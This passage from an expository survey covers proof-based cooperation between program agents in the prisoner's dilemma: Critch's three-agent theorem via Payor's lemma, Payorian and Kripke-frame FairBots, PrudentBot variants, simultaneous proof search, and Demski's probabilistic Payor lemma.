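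Critch says this shortens the proof of group cooperation from 18 lines of logic to roughly 6. The 18 lines include a proof of Löb's theorem, so the difference is much smaller for someone who already accepts the theorem. Line counts also don't measure how many symbols a limited search would have to cover. When a reader asked about limited proofs, the reply was a conjecture that didn't work out the proof lengths.

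### Three agents with three proof systems

Let A, B and C be the statements that agents 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, respectively, and let E be the statement that all three do. The agents use systems T₁, T₂ and T₃, which all extend PA. Critch defines a combined box □_E, where □_E φ means that T₁, T₂ and T₃ all prove φ.

*Critch's theorem.* Suppose PA proves these three statements about the agents:

- □_T₁(□_E E → E) → A
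- □_T₂(□_E E → E) → B
- □_T₃(□_E E → E) → C

Then PA proves E.

In words, each agent cooperates if its own system proves "if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". The proof is short:

1. Together, the three statements show that if all three systems prove □_E E → E, then all three agents cooperate.
2. In the combined notation, this is □_E(□_E E → E) → E.
3. By Payor's lemma, with E as x and the combined box as the box, PA proves E.

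The lemma requires the combined box to have properties P1 and P2. It has P1 because any theorem of PA is also a theorem of all three systems, and PA can check the three proofs. It has P2 because each system can combine its own proofs.

No step assumes that any of the systems is consistent. The agents could use PA+1, PA+¬Con(PA) and an inconsistent system, and all three would still cooperate. PA proves □_E E → E (line 4 of the lemma's proof), so every agent's search finds a proof of it.

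PA is the shared base system here. The 2013 derivation for FairBots also required the base system to prove, in general, that the agents' systems contain it. Critch's theorem requires only that the agents' systems contain it, because the argument applies P1 only to particular theorems.

Readers discussed whether the combined box describes a proof system of its own. Critch answered that it doesn't have to, but it does if each agent adds only finitely many axioms to PA. The combined system then has one extra axiom, which states that at least one agent's added axioms are all true.

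For infinite lists, a reader proposed one such "or" statement for every choice of finitely many axioms from each agent. Another reader objected that this would make the system too strong, because a single proof could mix axioms from different agents by choosing a real axiom from one agent and trivial truths from the others. But "this axiom or a trivial truth" is trivially true, so that choice adds nothing, and the second reader withdrew the objection.

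### An agent that can prove another's axioms consistent

One reader noticed that Critch's agents would also cooperate if they could prove that no joint proof of E exists, because "if all three systems prove E, then E" would then be trivially true. Another reader called this "a selfless and self-destructive property". The reply was that an agent can never prove that no joint proof exists, since its system would then be proving its own consistency.

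The reply is right for agents with the same axioms, but it fails for some agents with different axioms. Suppose agent 1 uses PA+1, agent 2 uses PA, and agent 3 is DefectBot. The outcome follows from Critch's definitions:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA proves that E is false.
2. If PA also proved E, it would be inconsistent. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so PA+1 proves that PA doesn't prove E.
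3. PA+1 therefore proves that the three systems don't all prove E, which makes □_E E → E trivially true.
4. Agent 1 finds this proof and cooperates with a defector.

Agent 2 defects because PA cannot prove its own consistency. Agent 1's axioms are all true, which would have protected a FairBot, but Agent 1 is exploited because it can prove another agent's axioms consistent. The original worry was that agents could not cooperate safely without such a proof.

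Payor described several related rules in March 2023, and one of them avoids this problem. Agent 1 cooperates if T₁ proves "if T₂ proves that agent 1 cooperates, then agent 2 cooperates", or □_T₂ A → B. If agent 2 is a FairBot, its code contains exactly this instruction, so the proof is easy. Agent 1 is also as safe as a FairBot with the same axioms:

1. Suppose agent 1 cooperates. Then T₁ proves □_T₂ A → B.
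2. Agent 1's search was a finite run, so PA proves A, and therefore T₂ does too. T₁ can verify this, so T₁ proves □_T₂ A.
3. T₁ therefore proves B. If T₁ is sound, agent 2 cooperates.

In an earlier version, agent 1 looked for a proof of "if agent 1 cooperates, then agent 2 cooperates". Supplying that proof required knowing that agent 1 would never cooperate for a reason agent 2 couldn't verify. Adding the box removed this assumption. For larger groups, Payor also suggested a single process that does the checking for everyone, but then every member has to assume that the process is reliable and hard to manipulate.

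### Simulations inside simulations

Three years later, a forum writer who uses the name transhumanist_atom_understander gave Payor's rule a more intuitive reading in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026). Let P mean that the agent cooperates and Q that its opponent does. The "Payorian FairBot" follows the rule

P ↔ □(□P → Q).

It cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent would cooperate if there were a proof that the agent cooperates.

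A Kripke frame is a set of possible worlds with arrows from each world to the worlds visible from it. The statement □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world visible from it. The agents' rules hold at every world. To prove that an agent cooperates, one assumes that it defects and shows that no arrangement of worlds fits the assumption.

When two Payorian FairBots play each other, it works like this:

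1. World 0 is the real game. Suppose the first agent defects there. By its rule, □(□P → Q) is false, so there is a visible world 1 where □P is true and Q is false.
2. World 1 is the first agent's simulation of its opponent, which assumes a proof that the first agent cooperates. The opponent defects in this simulation. By the opponent's rule, □(□Q → P) is false, so there is a world 2, visible from world 1, where □Q is true and P is false.
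3. World 2 is the simulated opponent's simulation of the first agent. But □P is true at world 1, so P must be true at world 2. This is a contradiction, so the first agent cooperates.

The same argument applies to the second agent. The author liked that the argument needs only two levels of simulation, "I imagine you imagining me". The author's proof for the original FairBot went four worlds deep and required the extra sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem. *How to read tableaux* (July 2026), by the same author, diagrams that proof, partly to show how unpleasant it is.

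The two FairBots nevertheless make the same moves. *Is there only one FairBot?*, also by this author, compares three definitions:

| Origin | Rule |
|---|---|
| Slepnev, 2010 | P ↔ □(P ↔ Q) |
| Barasz and colleagues | P ↔ □Q |
| Payor | P ↔ □(□P → Q) |

Substituting □Q for P in the first or last rule gives a theorem of provability logic. Each of these rules has only one solution, up to provable equivalence, so all three define the same agent. This argument depends on Löb's theorem. Payor's rule therefore simplifies the proof of cooperation without changing when the agent cooperates or what its safety depends on.

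The author wondered whether FairBot is the *only* unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself. A reader found that it is, if the rule contains no box inside another box. Such an unexploitable agent must be equivalent to one of four:

| The agent cooperates if and only if | Move against its own copy |
|---|---|
| Never | Defect |
| PA is inconsistent | Defect |
| PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates | Defect |
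| PA proves that the opponent cooperates | Cooperate |

The agent in the third row is WaitFairBot with K = 0, whose cooperation PA cannot prove.

Other such agents, with nested boxes, include one that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PrudentBot defects against that agent. The author explained that the agent is unexploitable, but PA+1 cannot prove that it is.

### The match against DefectBot

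In the comments on the Kripke-frame post, the author admitted to having missed why consistency assumptions are needed. The post had covered matches in which FairBot cooperates, but the author wrote that "it had somehow not occurred to me to try the simple exercise" of playing FairBot against DefectBot.

DefectBot never cooperates, so Q is false and the Payorian FairBot's rule becomes P ↔ □¬□P. The agent cooperates only if PA proves that P has no proof in PA. Any such proof would establish Con(PA), so if PA is consistent, the agent defects. Reaching that conclusion requires assuming that PA is consistent.

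In a Kripke frame, assuming consistency means assuming that at least one world is visible. If no world is visible from a given world, every statement with a box in front is trivially true there, including □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. In the match between two FairBots, the supposition that an agent defects supplies the visible worlds. Proving that an agent defects, however, requires assuming that a visible world exists.

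The author had also proposed a Payorian PrudentBot, which simulates its opponent twice, once assuming a proof that it cooperates and once assuming a proof that it defects. It cooperates if the opponent would do the same as it does in both cases:

P ↔ □((□P → Q) ∧ (□¬P → ¬Q)).

After the DefectBot match, the author thought the proposal was probably dead. To show that this agent cooperates with FairBot, one needs consistency inside the simulated world as well as in the real one, so PA itself would have to prove Con(PA). In fact, the agent fails against every opponent:

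1. Suppose its search succeeds. Then PA proves that □P implies Q and that □¬P implies ¬Q.
2. Q and ¬Q cannot both be true, so PA proves that □P and □¬P are not both true.
3. This means that PA proves its own consistency. If PA is consistent, the search therefore fails and the agent defects.

The author said this gave some intuition for why the original PrudentBot has to check something in PA+1. But moving only the new agent's search to PA+1 and leaving the inner boxes unchanged wouldn't be enough, because the agent would then cooperate with CooperateBot as well as FairBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, PA+1 proves that PA doesn't prove that it defects. The condition □¬P → ¬Q is then trivially true, so the search succeeds, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent cooperates. The original PrudentBot avoids this by testing its opponent against DefectBot, whose move doesn't depend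 on what anyone can prove about PrudentBot.

### Acting on the first report

The author then suggested designing the algorithm first and looking for the logic afterwards. In this model, an agent consists of a "quant" and a "manager". The quant searches through proofs in an unknown random order and gives the manager the first report it can prove. Each report states what the opponent will do if the agent cooperates and if the agent defects. A prudent manager cooperates if the report states that the opponent will do whatever the agent does, and defects after any other report.

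Anyone who knows the search order can run the agent to find out what it does. To predict its move for *every* order, one has to show that no contrary report can come first. Let M be the report that the opponent will match the agent's move. From the code, PA can prove only

□M ∧ Con(PA) → (the agent cooperates).

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every report, and the order would determine which came first. The same obstacle prevents PA from proving that a FairBot defects, but here it also affects cooperation.

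PrudentBot needs a consistency proof to show that its opponent's search would fail against DefectBot. In the first-report model, an opponent needs a consistency proof to predict the agent at all. If the agent searches PA, an opponent that reasons from PA+1 has the necessary axiom, but one that reasons from PA doesn't.

Consistency is enough only if two different reports contradict each other. If "defecting leads to cooperation" just means "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", they may not, because once PA proves that the agent cooperates, it also proves every statement that begins "if I defect". The author left open how a report should express consequences.

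Another participant suggested limiting the search for a contrary proof. Once the agent has a proof that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, it looks for a proof that it could defect and still receive cooperation, but only up to a length somewhat greater than that of the first proof. An opponent then has to rule out only finitely many proofs, which it can do without a consistency axiom, although its own proof may have to be long, as with limited PrudentBots. The participant hadn't checked the idea carefully.

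*From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) turned the first-report idea into a different kind of program, to avoid the length limit at which a real FairBot stops searching and defects. The new agent simultaneously searches for proofs that it should cooperate and proofs that it should defect, and acts on whichever it finds first. If it finds neither, it runs forever.

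A sequel, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (December 2026), describes a fair agent of this type. It cooperates when it finds a proof that "there is a proof that my opponent cooperates" and defects when it finds a proof that "a proof of my opponent's defection comes before any proof of mine". According to the post, the agent cooperates with its copy, defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's move would depend on the search order, which the author prefers to cooperating with everyone, as FairBot and PrudentBot would.

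In *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time* (2026), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, proposed that programs stop searching for proofs. Instead, each program constructs one particular proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates if the proof is valid. This takes only polynomial time, and because the program checks only that one proof, it can't find a contrary proof first. According to the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have an automated pipeline that writes machine-checked proofs of cooperation between pairs of programs for people to use.

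### Probabilities in place of proofs

Abram Demski sees another use for Payor's lemma. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), he argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is too sensitive to the strength of the agents' proof systems. If an agent is confident that two systems are sound, it shouldn't matter much which one it uses, yet the choice can decide whether agents cooperate. The choice has this effect for PrudentBots but not for FairBots. Demski would like agents to reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails.

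He had shown in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (March 2023) that Payor's lemma can survive the change. Let p(s) be the probability that an agent gives to a statement s, and let B(s) mean that p(s) is greater than some fixed c between 0 and 1. Demski assumes two rules:

- If T ⊢ a, then T ⊢ p(a) = 1.
- If T ⊢ a → b, then T ⊢ p(a) ≤ p(b).

P1 then holds for B, but P2 does not. With c = 0.9, an agent that assigns probability above 0.9 to both a and "if a, then b" can conclude only that b has probability above 0.8. The proof of Payor's lemma uses P2 only in line 2, where x → (□x → x) is a theorem. Demski's second rule covers that case, so the rest of the proof works with B in place of the box.

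These two rules alone allow an agent to give probability 1 to every statement, including contradictions. Demski therefore considers adding two more rules: that refutable statements have probability 0, and that p(a) + p(b) = p(a ∧ b) + p(a ∨ b). He doesn't know whether the four rules are consistent, because the language contains sentences such as "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5".

The rules imply p(⊥) = 0, so T proves ¬B(⊥), meaning that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. If the rules are consistent, Gödel's theorem prevents T from proving the corresponding statement about ordinary proofs, that T doesn't prove a contradiction. Löb's theorem must then fail for B, since T proves B(⊥) → ⊥ without proving ⊥. If c is at least 0.5, T also proves that the agent never believes both a statement and its negation, because their probabilities add up to 1. The Payorian PrudentBot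 failed because PA can't prove the corresponding fact about its own theorems.

The cautious proof search discussed with the 2013 results is similar, because PA can prove that the search never accepts both a statement and its negation. If PA is consistent and the search also has property P2, Payor's lemma applies to it even though Löb's theorem doesn't.

None of this yet provides a probabilistic PrudentBot. In 2025 Demski was still unsure how to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure for agents that use probabilities. He conjectures that some form of the lemma holds in many theories of self-referential probability, but calls his theorem "only very limited evidence" for that conjecture.
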